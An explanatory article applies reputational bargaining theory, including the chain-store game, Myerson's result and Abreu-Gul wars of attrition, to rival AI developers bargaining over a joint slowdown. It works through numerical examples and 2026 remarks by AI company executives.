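# Reputation and committed types in bargaining between rival AI developers

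## What rival developers bargain over, and what it means to be committed

Reputational bargaining is a branch of game theory about negotiators who do not know whether the other side would ever give way. Some bargainers hold to a position whatever the consequences. Others would drop the same position if everyone knew they could, and they gain by being mistaken for the first kind. Economists developed the theory for two parties dividing a sum of money. It also applies to companies that race to build advanced AI and might all be safer if they slowed down together, because rivals will treat a company that may never slow down differently from one that surely would if offered good enough terms.

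At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026, the heads of two such companies talked about slowing down. Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* reports that Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause. He answered, "I think so," but added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the whole world agreed, at least on minimum standards.

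In a second session, for which the World Economic Forum published a transcript, Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good but would take coordination. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, thought AI better than people at everything might be one or two years away, but said he preferred Hassabis's estimate of five to ten. Asked why he did not just slow down, he replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that they could work that out.

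Some accounts make Amodei sound more definite about a pause than he was. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* quotes him as saying "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." The World Economic Forum's transcript and another in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) attribute those words to Hassabis. So Hassabis said he would probably back a pause if everyone joined it, while Amodei said he would like more time.

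### The gain from slowing down together

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from these remarks, which they also attribute to Amodei, and model two firms whose research raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profit from further progress, each firm continues its research regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, each firm prefers to stop if and only if the other stops too.

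The difference affects how hard a deal is to achieve. In a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Transformer described the executives' situation, each side does better by carrying on even after the other has stopped, so a deal needs someone to enforce it. Hassabis's answer fits the high-risk case better, since he said in effect that he would have reason enough to pause if everyone else did.

Developers who all prefer a joint slowdown to a race can still disagree about its terms. A freeze at today's capabilities favors whichever developer is ahead, and a cap on computing power favors one that gets more out of each chip. One developer has to give up more of its plans than another, and each would prefer that its rival give up more.

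Let the total gain from a joint slowdown be 1, and let a developer's share be larger the less it gives up of its own plans. Suppose two developers would both be safe enough if they dropped four planned training runs between them. If the first drops one and the second drops three, their shares are 3/4 and 1/4. If each insists on dropping only one, each is demanding 3/4, the demands add up to 1.5, and nobody is willing to drop the other two runs. Two developers who demand shares a1 and a2 have something to bargain about whenever a1 + a2 is greater than 1.

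This picture is a simplification, and in places a severe one. The gain from a real slowdown is not fixed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the leading firm's technology, so safety does not improve if the laggard drops a training run while the leader carries on. Two developers may also value the same training run very differently. The picture also leaves out enforcement, although Amodei's complaint was that nobody could make the other side keep to an agreement. It does keep the basic conflict, in which both sides lose if there is no deal and each wants the deal in which the other gives up more.

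### What two flexible bargainers would agree on

Suppose first that neither developer is stubborn. Each is a rational type, meaning a player that is free to choose and picks whatever serves it best, and each knows that the other is rational too.

The developers have a reason to agree because a share of the gain is worth less to them the later they agree on it. Economists describe this with a discount rate r, where a higher r means the value falls faster. A share x agreed at time t is worth x·e^(−rt) today. At a rate of 20% a year, half of the gain in a year's time is worth about 0.41 now, so a developer with that rate would accept any share above about 0.41 today rather than wait a year for 0.5.

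Ariel Rubinstein worked out in 1982 what two such players do when they take turns to make offers. Let the time between offers be Δ, and let x1 be the share that player 1 keeps when it is player 1's turn to propose, with x2 defined in the same way for player 2. Player 1 has no reason to offer more than player 2 could get by refusing and proposing next, and an offer of less would fail. So player 1 offers exactly that amount:

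1 − x1 = e^(−r2Δ) · x2

By the same reasoning player 2 offers 1 − x2 = e^(−r1Δ) · x1. Solving the two equations gives

x1 = (1 − e^(−r2Δ)) / (1 − e^(−(r1+r2)Δ))

and as the time between offers shrinks towards zero, this approaches r2/(r1 + r2). That is the Rubinstein split. Each player's share grows with the other's impatience. If player 1 discounts at 10% a year and player 2 at 30%, player 1 gets 0.3/0.4, or 3/4, which in the example means that player 2 drops three of the four training runs. The two agree at once, since both can work out in advance where the haggling would lead.

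*Reputational Bargaining*, a survey by Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), reports critics' complaint that this answer depends on details no outsider can observe, such as whether one side can make offers more often than the other. Abreu and Gul (2000), whose *Bargaining and Reputation* set up the standard model, object that the slight cost of waiting for the next offer, a marginal feature of the situation, determines the whole outcome. They concede that one could say much the same of their own theory, in which a slight chance of stubbornness has that effect. Their defence is that a small chance of stubbornness, unlike the small costs of waiting between offers, can grow into a large one as the talks go on.

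### Committed types

Fanning and Wolitzky open their survey with Thomas Schelling's view, from 1960, that bargaining is a "struggle to establish commitments to favorable bargaining positions". If a bargainer has visibly lost the power to accept less than 3/4, the other side can get only 1/4 or nothing, and does better to take 1/4. The bargainer therefore gains from being unable to concede. It is hard to be believed, though, because every bargainer would like the other side to think that it cannot concede. Later theorists developed the idea in two ways. Some added explicit moves by which a player can try to bind itself. Others, in what is called reputational bargaining, left out such moves and assumed that a player might already be bound, with the other side unable to tell.

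A committed type is a player that follows a course set in advance and does not respond to incentives. The literature also calls such players behavioural, obstinate or irrational, though "irrational" is slightly misleading because the player need not be foolish. A developer might be committed because its founders are convinced that they must get there first, because a government will not let it stop, or because its charter leaves no choice. The theory requires only that no offer or threat will change the course. The symbol z denotes the probability, before the bargaining starts, that a player is committed.

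Abreu and Gul use the simplest committed type. It always demands the same share, accepts any offer at least that good and refuses everything else. This is a stationary type. For AI developers three kinds of commitment are worth telling apart:

- A tough type never slows down, whatever its rivals do. In terms of shares it demands nearly everything, because it will give up nothing. Fudenberg and Koh call it a "crazy type", and they use the word trust for the probability a firm gives to its rival being rational instead.
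- A cautious type keeps to a fixed safety limit, whatever its rivals do. A developer that will not train a system above some level of risk, even if it loses the race as a result, is of this type.
- A conditional type slows down as long as its rival slows down, and races once the rival has raced. Its conduct changes with the rival's, but the rule behind the conduct does not.

A rival that is sure it faces a tough type can only decide whether to slow down alone. A rival that is sure it faces a cautious type has no reason to offer anything for that developer's restraint, because it will get it anyway. Only the conditional type will show restraint in return for its rival's restraint.

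A rational developer can act like any of the three for as long as it benefits from doing so. Abreu and Gul consider this ability to pretend more important than how many bargainers really are inflexible.

### Commitment, capability and preferences

Suppose a developer turns down a reasonable proposal for a joint slowdown. Its rivals could attribute the refusal to its capability, since it may be further ahead than they think and expect to win soon. They could also attribute it to its preferences, since it may think a disaster is unlikely or lose little by waiting for a better offer. Or the developer may be committed, and would have refused any proposal.

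The refusal looks the same in each case, but the sensible response differs. Inspecting the developer's systems would settle the doubt about capability. Better evidence of danger might change the mind of a developer that thinks the risk is small, and a more generous offer might win over one that only wants better terms. Neither would change a tough type's mind. Rivals can only find out whether they are facing one, which takes time because a rational developer may be imitating a tough type.

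Most of the older work on bargaining with private information dealt with preferences, such as a seller's costs, what a buyer would pay, and how patient each of them is. Abreu and Gul separate their question from these "fundamentals". They assume that everyone knows how patient both players are, and that each player is unsure only about whether the other is committed, and to what. A separate literature studies uncertainty about capability in races where firms cannot see each other's progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, each firm's technology depends only on how long it has been in the race, so firms have little private information about their progress. Real developers are unsure about preferences, commitment and capability at once, and a model of commitment covers only one part of their problem.

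### Learning from a rival that holds out

A player's reputation is the probability its rivals currently assign to its being committed. It starts at z, and the rivals revise it based on what the player does, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. They compare how likely the player's behavior would be if it were committed with how likely it would be if it were not.

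Suppose a rival initially has a 5% chance of being committed, and a rational rival would have conceded by now (accepted the other side's demand) with probability 60%. This rival has not conceded. A committed rival was certain to hold out, so the probability that the rival is committed and still holding out is 0.05. A rational rival had a 40% chance of holding out, so the probability that the rival is rational and still holding out is 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. The total probability of seeing a rival still holding out is 0.43. The rival's reputation, which is the probability that it is committed, is now 0.05/0.43, or about 12%.

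Fanning and Wolitzky write the general formula as z/(1 − F), where F is the overall probability that the player would have conceded by now. Here F is 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.57. If the rival holds out through a second stretch like the first, its reputation rises to about 25% just by not conceding. By the time 99% of rational rivals would have conceded, its reputation is 84%.

How fast a reputation grows depends on what people expected of a rational player. If a rational rival would certainly have held out too, then F is zero and the reputation stays at 5%, however long the wait. The same applies to statements. Nonzero remarked that Hassabis's answer about a pause was easy to give, because nobody expected all the other companies to agree any time soon. A tough developer could have given the same answer without giving anything up, so rivals had little reason to revise their view of Google DeepMind.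 The letter that staff of several AI companies signed in July 2026 was no better a test, because it called for tools to "pace" development but did not ask any company to slow down at that point (Fortune, 2026).

The example took the 60% as given, but theorists derive it. How soon a rational rival concedes depends on whether it expects the other side to concede first. That depends on the strength of its own reputation, which depends on how soon people expect a rational player in its place to concede. Theorists resolve this circularity by looking for an equilibrium with beliefs, usually a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which consists of a plan of action for each player and a set of beliefs. Every rational player's plan is its best choice given its beliefs and the others' plans, and the beliefs follow from the plans by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. When both sides may be committed, the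 result is a war of attrition, in which each side loses by waiting but hopes that the other concedes first.

Bayes' rule does not apply when a player makes an offer that, according to the players' plans, nobody would ever make. The theorist may then assume almost any belief about that player. This was a serious problem for models in which both sides have private preferences. Fanning and Wolitzky describe how a player that departs from the expected course can be taken for the weakest possible type and treated accordingly. Fear of that can sustain almost any pattern of behaviour, including one in which the parties never trade. Committed types remove much of the problem. Because they make their demand and stick to it no matter what, there is always some chance of seeing a player insist on that demand, so Bayes' rule always determines what a rival should believe on seeing it. A rival cannot conclude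 that a developer which keeps insisting must be the weakest type, because a committed developer would also insist.

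## How one possibly committed player gains

In the simplest case, only one player may be committed, and everyone knows that its opponents are rational. Economists first solved this case for a firm defending its markets against newcomers, and later for a bargainer. In both settings, a rational player can do nearly as well as a committed one, even if its opponents think commitment very unlikely. Whether this holds in repeated contests between AI developers is much less clear, because the main result for repeated contests assumes that opponents do not care about the future.

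### The chain-store game

A chain store has a shop in each of several towns. In one town after another, a local firm decides whether to open a competing shop, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If the local firm stays out, it earns 0 and the chain earns m, which is greater than 1. If it enters, the chain can either share the market or fight with steep price cuts. Sharing gives the chain 0 and the entrant b, which is between 0 and 1. Fighting gives the chain −1 and the entrant b − 1, a loss. Reinhard Selten devised the game, and these payoffs come from *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982).

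Selten showed that if everyone knows the payoffs, a rational chain never fights an entrant, even though one would expect it to fight the first few to scare off the rest. In the last town there is nobody left to scare, so the chain shares the market, and the last entrant comes in because it can work this out. Nothing the chain does in the second-to-last town can change that, so it has no reason to fight there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that this is odd, because even if the chain had fought every entrant so far, the next one would still be certain that the chain would share.

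Both pairs of economists remove the paradox by making entrants slightly unsure what kind of chain they face. In Kreps and Wilson's version, entrants think there is a probability z that the chain enjoys fighting and will therefore fight every time. Milgrom and Roberts let entrants suspect that the chain follows a simple fixed rule. In both versions, the chain may be a committed type, and a rational chain can imitate one.

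A rational chain loses 1 by fighting in the current town. But if it shares a market even once, everyone learns that it is rational, and by Selten's argument it earns 0 in every remaining town. Suppose there are 20 towns, with b = 1/2, m = 2 and z = 10%. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, the first 17 entrants stay out because they expect that even a rational chain would probably or certainly fight them. The chain earns 34 in those towns without fighting, whereas it would earn nothing if everyone knew it was rational.

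Over the last three towns, a rational chain stops reliably pretending to be committed, because it has too little future profit left to protect. Entrant 18 comes in, and a rational chain fights with probability 1/3. Always fighting would be no better, because entrant 19 would then learn nothing from a fight and would not be deterred. If entrants expected a rational chain never to fight here, they would take a fight as proof of commitment, and a rational chain would then want to fight. The overall chance of a fight is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3, or 0.4, and a fight raises the chain's reputation to 0.1/0.4, or 25%, which is just enough to make entrant 19 indifferent between entering and staying out. In the last town a rational chain always shares.

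Kreps and Wilson find that even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain likes fighting keeps entrants out as long as there are more than ten towns to go. According to Milgrom and Roberts, entrants might stay out even if they all know that the chain is rational, provided they are not sure that the others know it too. But the chain needs some patience. If it values the next town's profit at less than 1/(m + 1) of this town's, which is a third when m = 2, it gives in to the first entrant.

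Kreps and Wilson worried that a theorist using their method can get almost any behavior out of a model by picking the small doubt cleverly, and game theory provides no basis for choosing one. The same worry applies to AI developers, because a developer whose rivals suspect it of being a tough type has a different type to imitate than one whose rivals suspect it of being a conditional type.

### Counting surprises

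A later result, from Fudenberg and Levine's *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989), partly answers that worry. In their model, one long-lived player meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays only once but sees all earlier play. Both sides choose at the same time in each round. The Stackelberg action is the one the long-lived player would most like to be committed to, and the Stackelberg payoff is what it would get if opponents were sure of that commitment. If there is any chance z that the player is a type that always takes this action, a patient enough rational player gets at least nearly the Stackelberg payoff in every Nash equilibrium. This guarantee is just as strong if opponents suspect that the player may be one of many other types.

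The proof limits how many times the player can surprise its opponents. Suppose an opponent resists only when it thinks the committed action is less than 50% likely, and a rational player takes that action in every round. Each opponent that resists then sees the player take an action that it had thought less than 50% likely but that a committed type was certain to take. By Bayes' rule, the player's reputation at least doubles. If it starts at 1%, six surprises raise it to 64% or more. A seventh would raise it above 100%, which is impossible, so at most six opponents resist, even if the game goes on forever.

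In general, suppose opponents resist only when they think the committed action has a probability of at most π. After n resisted rounds the reputation is at least z/πⁿ, and since this cannot exceed 1,

n ≤ ln z / ln π

With z = 0.01 and π = 0.5, the limit is 6.6, so six rounds. Cutting the prior to 0.1% raises it only to nine, which is why very unlikely types can matter so much. Manea (2016) sets up the proof in *Reputation* by counting the periods in which opponents thought the committed action unlikely. Kreps and Wilson had already used a version of this step. Their entrant enters only if the chain will share with probability at least 1 − b, so with b = 1/2 every fight at least doubles the chain's reputation.

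Patience matters because the resisted rounds may all come at the start. Suppose the player earns 2 when an opponent gives way and −1 when one resists, and that opponents resist in the first six rounds and give way in every later one. If the player values each round at 99% of the one before, its discounted average is about 1.82 per round. At 90%, the average falls to about 0.59.

Fudenberg and Levine add that the result needs changing when the players do not move at the same time, because opponents may then be unable to tell different strategies apart. This would be a problem for a conditional type, because it looks exactly like a tough type as long as its rival keeps racing. It can build a reputation for reciprocating only after a rival shows restraint.

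### A bargainer who may be committed

A bargainer usually faces one opponent, who can wait and stays until there is a deal, unlike the entrants in the chain-store game, who come and go. Roger Myerson showed in 1991 that a player who might be committed gains in this setting too. In his model, two players take turns making offers, and one of them has a small chance of being a stationary type that always demands a share *a*. Fanning and Wolitzky report that when both players are patient relative to the time between offers, the possibly committed player gets close to *a* or more, however patient the players are relative to each other.

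This can reverse the Rubinstein split. Suppose player 1 discounts at 30% a year and player 2 at 10%. If everyone knew that both were rational, player 1 would get 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. But if there is a 1% chance that player 1 is committed to demanding 3/4, and player 2 is certainly rational, player 1 gets nearly 3/4 when offers are frequent enough. In the example with four training runs, player 1 would now drop one instead of three.

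*Lecture 12* (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out the proof in two steps, for any bargaining procedure that lets player 1 make offers often enough. The first step shows that player 2 must accept by some finite time if player 1 keeps insisting. Player 2 can have 1/4 of the gain now. By refusing, it could get at most the whole gain, which, discounted at 10% a year, is worth only 0.1 today if it comes in 23 years. Player 2 will therefore refuse for 23 years only if it sees at least a 1/6 chance that player 1 will drop its demand in that time. Each time player 1 insists throughout such a period, its reputation rises by a factor of at least 6/5. Starting from 1%, its reputation can rise this much only 25 times before reaching 100%, so player 2 must accept within about 600 years.

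The bound is finite but too long to be useful in practice. The second step shows that the wait is almost zero when offers are frequent. Let T be the latest time at which player 2 would accept, and suppose player 1 has insisted until a tenth of a year before T. A rational player 1 can get 3/4 by insisting for another tenth of a year, so it will not settle for less than the discounted value of that share, 0.75 × e^(−0.03). Player 2 can therefore get at most 1 − 0.75 × e^(−0.03), or about 0.272, compared with 0.25 from accepting at once, so it gains at most about 0.022 by waiting.

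Player 2 also loses by waiting. Suppose it waits until only a twentieth of that tenth of a year is left, and player 1 still hasn't given in. Player 2 is then worse off by about 0.00125, even counting what it could still hope to gain. The wait is worthwhile only if player 2 thinks there is at least a 5% chance that player 1 gives in during that stretch. Player 2 needs about the same 5% chance in the next stretch, which lasts until a twentieth of the remaining time is left, and in each one after that, because the possible gain and the loss from waiting shrink together.

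If there were 90 such stretches, the probability that player 1 gets through all of them without giving in would be at most 0.95⁹⁰, or just under 1%. But a committed player 1 never gives in, and the chance that player 1 is committed is at least 1%, so player 2 cannot be willing to wait that long. Any fixed length of time has room for 90 stretches with an offer in each if offers are frequent enough, so T must shrink towards zero as offers become more frequent. This result is only about the limit. The last of the 90 stretches would be immeasurably short, so the proof doesn't show how frequent offers must be in practice.

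Wolitzky also notes that the second step fails if player 1 might be a type that insists up to some date and then accepts anything. Player 2 would then have a reason to wait even if a rational player 1 would never give in.

### When the opponent is patient too

Myerson's result holds against a patient opponent, but Fudenberg and Levine's does not. Their counting argument assumes that opponents resist only when they doubt that the committed action is coming in this round. An opponent who expects to play later rounds may resist even when it is nearly sure that the action is coming.

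One reason is to test the other player. Suppose a single entrant faces the chain in endlessly repeated rounds, with b = 1/2, and values each round at 95% of the one before. The entrant is 90% sure the chain will fight, but thinks that if the chain shares once, it will share forever. If the entrant enters, it loses 0.5 if the chain fights and earns profits worth 10 in total if the chain shares. One attempt is therefore worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55, so the entrant enters. An entrant that plays only once would expect to lose 0.4 and would stay out.

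A more patient opponent needs a smaller chance of success before it tries again. A fight that the entrant thought 90% likely is little surprise, so it raises the chain's reputation by a ninth instead of doubling it. The limit on resisted rounds then rises from 6 to 43, which is ln(0.01)/ln(0.9) rounded down, and the average payoff the long-lived player can count on falls from about 1.82 to about 0.95.

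A patient opponent may also resist as punishment, accepting losses now so that a rational player would lose too much by keeping to the committed course. Or it may fear giving way, because it expects a rational player to respond to any weakness by taking more. In that case the opponent resists in every round, and a rational player keeps acting exactly as a committed one would. The opponent then learns nothing, so the player's reputation never grows.

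*Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests* (Schmidt, 1993) identifies a class of games in which reputation still works. A game has conflicting interests if the strategy player 1 would most like to commit to holds player 2 to its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff player 1 can force on it. The chain-store game is an example, since a chain that always fights holds the entrant to 0, which the entrant can always get by staying out. Player 2 then has nothing further to lose by giving way, so it resists only if it expects player 1 to abandon the commitment strategy soon. Schmidt proves that player 1 gets at least its commitment payoff in any Nash equilibrium as its discount factor approaches one. Player 2's discount factor stays fixed, so the result is most useful to a player who is much more patient than its opponent.

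Outside that class, predictions become less precise. Pei (2023) writes in *Lecture 7* that sharp predictions are hard to get when both players are patient, and cites Cripps and Thomas (1997) and Chan (2000) in connection with folk theorems for reputation models. A folk theorem shows that almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could secure on its own. Where one holds, a small chance of commitment no longer determines who gets what.

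Rival AI developers look much more like patient opponents than like a series of local shops. The same few companies compete over each generation of models, and each company's position in the next round depends on its result in this one. A developer therefore has good reason to test whether a rival's refusal to slow down is genuine.

Schmidt's condition also fits only part of what the developers are contesting. In the high-risk case that Fudenberg and Koh describe, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does, so a developer would most like its rivals to be sure that it will stop when they do. A rival that responds by stopping gets the benefit of a joint slowdown, which is far above its minimax payoff, so the condition fails. A dispute over terms comes closer to meeting the condition, because a developer would most like to be committed to dropping none of the four training runs, which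 would leave its rival with almost none of the gain. Schmidt's result therefore helps a developer that wants a reputation for hard terms more than it helps one that wants a reputation for cooperating, and even then the developer would have to be far more patient than its rival.

Myerson's result avoids these problems because agreement ends the bargaining. It would apply to developers only if neither side could later back out of an agreed slowdown. Otherwise, they would be playing a repeated game. The result also requires everyone to be certain that one of the two developers is rational, and Kreps and Wilson found that behavior changes a great deal without that certainty. In their model, when the entrant may be tough as well, both sides have a reputation to protect, and both may keep fighting at a loss.

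## When both sides may be committed

When neither developer can be sure that the other is rational, both have a reason to hold out. Abreu and Gul showed that bargaining under these conditions becomes a war of attrition with only one equilibrium. One side often gives in at the start, but if it doesn't, both may hold out for years, even if they are rational.

### The concession game

Two developers bargain over the gain from a joint slowdown, which is worth 1. Player 1 demands 0.6 and player 2 demands 0.7, so the demands add up to 1.3 and only one can be met. Each player has a 5% chance of being a stationary type and discounts at 10% a year. This example takes the demands as given, although a rational player would choose its demand carefully.

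Either player can concede at any moment. If player 2 concedes, player 1 gets the 0.6 it demands and player 2 gets the remaining 0.4. If player 1 concedes, it gets 0.3 and player 2 gets 0.7. Each player gets 0.3 more when the other concedes than when it does. This difference is always the same for both players because it equals a1 + a2 − 1, the amount by which their demands exceed the total available. If neither ever concedes, both get nothing.

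### Why a compromise offer amounts to conceding

Real negotiators can do more than hold out or give in. For instance, player 1 could propose an even split. But a committed player 1 would never do that, so player 2 would learn that player 1 is rational, while player 1 still wouldn't know whether player 2 is committed to 0.7. By Myerson's result, player 2 can get almost 0.7 by continuing to insist if offers are frequent, so it has no reason to accept 0.5. Player 1 ends up with about 0.3, which it could have had by accepting player 2's demand at the start.

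It doesn't help player 1 if player 2 responds by dropping its own pretense, as Kodritsch (2012) explains in *Abreu and Gul*, a set of lecture slides on the paper. Player 2 would admit to being rational only in return for terms at least as good as the 0.7 it can get by continuing to pretend to be committed. So a player that stops imitating a committed type gets about the same whether it accepts or makes a counter-offer, and it only has to decide how long to hold out.

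This leaves no room for haggling, and Wolitzky acknowledges that the prediction does not match the facts. Studies of union contracts find more compromise settlements than a war of attrition would produce, and few cases in which one side gives in completely. In data on online sales, bargainers often offer to split the difference. In this model, a developer that softened its terms slightly would have given away its whole position, which is hard to believe. Fanning and Wolitzky note that a model would avoid the prediction if its committed types followed more complicated rules, such as lowering their demands over time.

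### How fast each side gives in

Suppose player 2 is rational and both players are still holding out. It can concede now and get 0.4, or wait for a short time Δ. Waiting costs it r2(1 − a1)Δ, or 0.04Δ, because a share of 0.4 loses value at 10% a year. But player 1 may concede in the meantime. If player 1's concession rate is λ1, the probability of this is λ1Δ, and player 2 would then be better off by 0.3. Player 2 is indifferent between waiting and conceding when the expected gain equals the cost:

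λ1(a1 + a2 − 1) = r2(1 − a1)

Dividing by the overlap gives player 1's concession rate, and the same reasoning about player 1's choice gives player 2's:

λ1 = r2(1 − a1)/(a1 + a2 − 1) = 0.04/0.3 ≈ 0.133

λ2 = r1(1 − a2)/(a1 + a2 − 1) = 0.03/0.3 = 0.1

No other concession rates are possible in equilibrium. If player 1 conceded more slowly than this, a rational player 2 would rather concede immediately than wait. If player 1 conceded faster, player 2 would hold out for as long as that lasted. Player 1 would have no chance of winning during that time, so it would do better to concede right away.

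λ1 is the rate at which player 2, not knowing whether player 1 is committed, expects player 1 to concede. A committed player 1 never concedes, so as player 1's reputation grows, a rational player 1 has to concede faster to keep the overall rate constant. When its reputation reaches 50%, a rational player 1 concedes at twice the overall rate, or about 0.27 a year.

If player 1 does not concede at the very start, the probability that it is still holding out at time t is e^(−λ1t), and by Bayes' rule its reputation is z1·e^(λ1t). This reaches 1 at

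T1 = −ln(z1)/λ1

which is player 1's time to certainty, meaning how long it must hold out before player 2 believes for sure that it is committed. In the example T1 is 22.5 years, and the same formula gives 30.0 years for player 2. These times are long only because the players are patient. If the gain lost value at 10% a month instead of 10% a year, they would be 22.5 and 30.0 months.

### Why one side may concede at once

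The two times to certainty conflict. If neither player conceded at the start and both held out for 22.5 years, player 1's reputation would be 100% but player 2's would be only 47%. A rational player 2 would then be certain that player 1 would never concede, so it would concede immediately. Shortly before that point, player 1 would know that player 2 had a 53% chance of conceding within days, so it would stop conceding and wait. But if player 1 waited, player 2 would have no reason to hold out through those last days, and the players would no longer concede at constant rates.

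Both reputations must therefore reach 100% at the same time. After the start the rates are fixed, so the only way to achieve this is for player 2, whose reputation grows more slowly, to concede with some probability right at the start. If it holds out instead, its reputation jumps. To reach 100% in 22.5 years at its rate of 0.1, player 2's reputation has to start from 10.6% instead of 5%. The jump is this large if the chance of an immediate concession is 53%, since 0.05/0.47 is about 0.106. In general, when player 1 has the shorter time to certainty, the probability that player 2 concedes at once is

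F2(0) = 1 − z2·z1^(−λ2/λ1)

Fanning and Wolitzky compare this to a race in which the slower player needs a head start to finish level.

In this example, player 1 never concedes at the start. If both players might concede then, each would gain by waiting an instant to see whether the other did. A similar argument rules out a sudden burst of concessions later. If player 2 were likely to concede on a particular day, player 1 would not concede just before it, so player 2 would do better to concede earlier. After the start, both players concede at constant rates until both reputations reach 100%, by which time every rational player has conceded.

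| Time since the start | Player 1's reputation | Player 2's reputation | Chance of no deal yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | 5% | 11% | 47% |
| 5 years | 10% | 17% | 15% |
| 10 years | 19% | 29% | 5% |
| 15 years | 37% | 47% | 1% |
| 20 years | 72% | 78% | 0.4% |
| 22.5 years | 100% | 100% | 0.25% |

Few of these contests last anywhere near 22.5 years. More than half end immediately, and 85% end within five years.

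Without committed types, the same contest has many equilibria. Kodritsch gives one in which player 1 is certain to concede immediately and another in which player 2 is, and the theory provides no reason to expect one more than the other. Even a tiny chance of commitment on both sides removes this ambiguity, because the two reputations can reach 100% at the same time in only one way.

### What the waiting costs

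A rational player 2 can expect 0.40, no more than it would get by accepting player 1's demand at the start. Player 1 gets 0.6 if player 2 concedes at once. If not, player 1 is indifferent between conceding and waiting, so it can expect 0.3. On average, player 1 can expect about 0.46. Together they can expect 0.86, so about 0.14 of the gain is lost. Part of this loss comes from the chance of meeting a committed opponent, but even if both players are rational, they lose about 0.12 on average to delay.

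Two rational players could avoid this loss by agreeing immediately, but a player can only prove that it is rational by accepting the worse terms. Rational players also could not all concede at the start. If they did, anyone who held out for even a moment would seem certain to be committed and the other side would give in, so each rational player would want to hold out. Rational players therefore have to spread their concessions over time, and a few wait for many years.

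The loss is larger when the players are evenly matched. If both demanded 0.7 in the example, neither would concede at once. A rational player could then expect only 0.3, and 0.4 of the gain would go to waste.

Two committed players never agree, because each refuses anything less than its demand and the gain is too small to satisfy both. If each player has a 5% chance of being committed, the chance that both are is 1 in 400, which is why Abreu and Gul attribute the inefficiency more to late agreements than to failures to agree. That conclusion depends on commitment being unlikely. If each developer had a 30% chance of being committed, 9% of pairs would never reach a deal.

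Delay and failure are common in real bargaining. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) cites data from eBay's Best Offer platform, where only about a third of negotiations ended in immediate agreement and many ended with no agreement. These figures fit a model with some committed bargainers, but also one in which buyers and sellers are each unsure how much the other values the item.

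### What makes a player strong

The player with the shorter time to certainty has the advantage. Comparing T1 with T2 shows that player 1 is the stronger if

r1(1 − a2)·(−ln z1) < r2(1 − a1)·(−ln z2)

A player is therefore stronger if it is more patient, if its rival thinks it more likely to be committed, or if it demands less. In the example, player 2 would be as strong as player 1 if it discounted at 7.5% instead of 10%, if player 1's prior probability that it is committed were 10.6% instead of 5%, or if it demanded 0.6 instead of 0.7. If player 1 were far more patient than player 2, a rational player 2 would almost always concede at once.

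Player 1 is the stronger player even though its concession rate is higher. A rational player 1 gives in faster, so each year that player 1 holds out is better evidence that it is committed.

This also explains why modest demands help. If player 1 demands less, player 2 gets more by conceding and so loses more by waiting. Player 2 will then keep waiting only if player 1 is quite likely to give in soon, which makes player 1's reputation grow quickly while it holds out. If a player offers its rival almost nothing, its reputation grows more slowly, because the rival loses hardly anything by waiting.

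This badly hurts a developer that imitates a tough type. Suppose player 1 demands 0.95 instead of 0.6, and player 2 still demands 0.7. Player 1's time to certainty rises to about 390 years, while player 2's is 65. Player 1 now has to concede at once with probability 0.92, and it can expect only 0.3. To reach certainty as soon as player 2, it would need player 2 to start out believing with a probability of about 61% that player 1 was a tough type. In this model, then, pretending that one will never slow down is a poor way to get good terms, unless rivals already think it fairly likely.

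The priors matter less than one might expect, because only their logarithms enter the comparison. If both priors fall from 5% to 0.1%, the times to certainty rise to 51.8 and 69.1 years, and the probability that player 2 concedes at once rises from 0.53 to 0.82. The race is longer, so player 1's faster growth gives it a larger lead. To reach certainty at the same time as player 1, player 2 would now need a prior 5.6 times as high as player 1's, up from about twice as high.

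Rarer commitment therefore reduces the waste. With priors of 0.1%, player 1 can expect about 0.55 and player 2 still 0.40, so only about 0.05 of the gain is wasted. In the rare-commitment limit, player 2 is certain to concede at once, player 1 gets its full 0.6, and nothing is wasted. The exception is an exact tie, such as when both players demand 0.7 and are otherwise identical. In that case neither concedes at once, however small the priors are.

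### One reputation and two rivals

Most AI developers have more than one rival, which may make a reputation for toughness less useful. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser study a central player that has a separate dispute with each of two rivals, who can see every concession. The central player is either committed in both disputes or rational in both. If it gives in to one rival, the other learns that it is rational, so it has to give in to that rival too.

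Suppose each dispute is over a gain of 1, and all three developers demand 0.6 and discount at 10% a year. The prior probability of being committed is 6% for the central developer, 16% for a strong rival and 4% for a weak one. If each dispute took place in private, the central developer would be the weaker side against the strong rival and could expect 0.40. The weak rival would concede at once with probability 1/3, so the central developer could expect 0.47 from that dispute and 0.87 in total.

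When everyone can see both disputes, the strong rival starts by waiting while the other two bargain. The central developer now loses more by holding out, because conceding would settle both disputes and bring it 0.8 instead of 0.4. To make holding out worthwhile, the weak rival has to concede twice as fast as before, at a rate of 0.4 a year. The weak rival's reputation then rises from 4% to 16%, level with the strong rival's, in about 3.5 years.

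The central developer's reputation has to reach 16% at the same moment, but at its rate of 0.2 it only doubles in that time, so it has to start from 8%. Since the prior is 6%, the developer must concede to both rivals at once with probability 1/4. It can now expect only 0.80 in total. The weak rival's expected share rises from 0.40 to 0.45, while the strong rival's falls from about 0.53 to 0.48.

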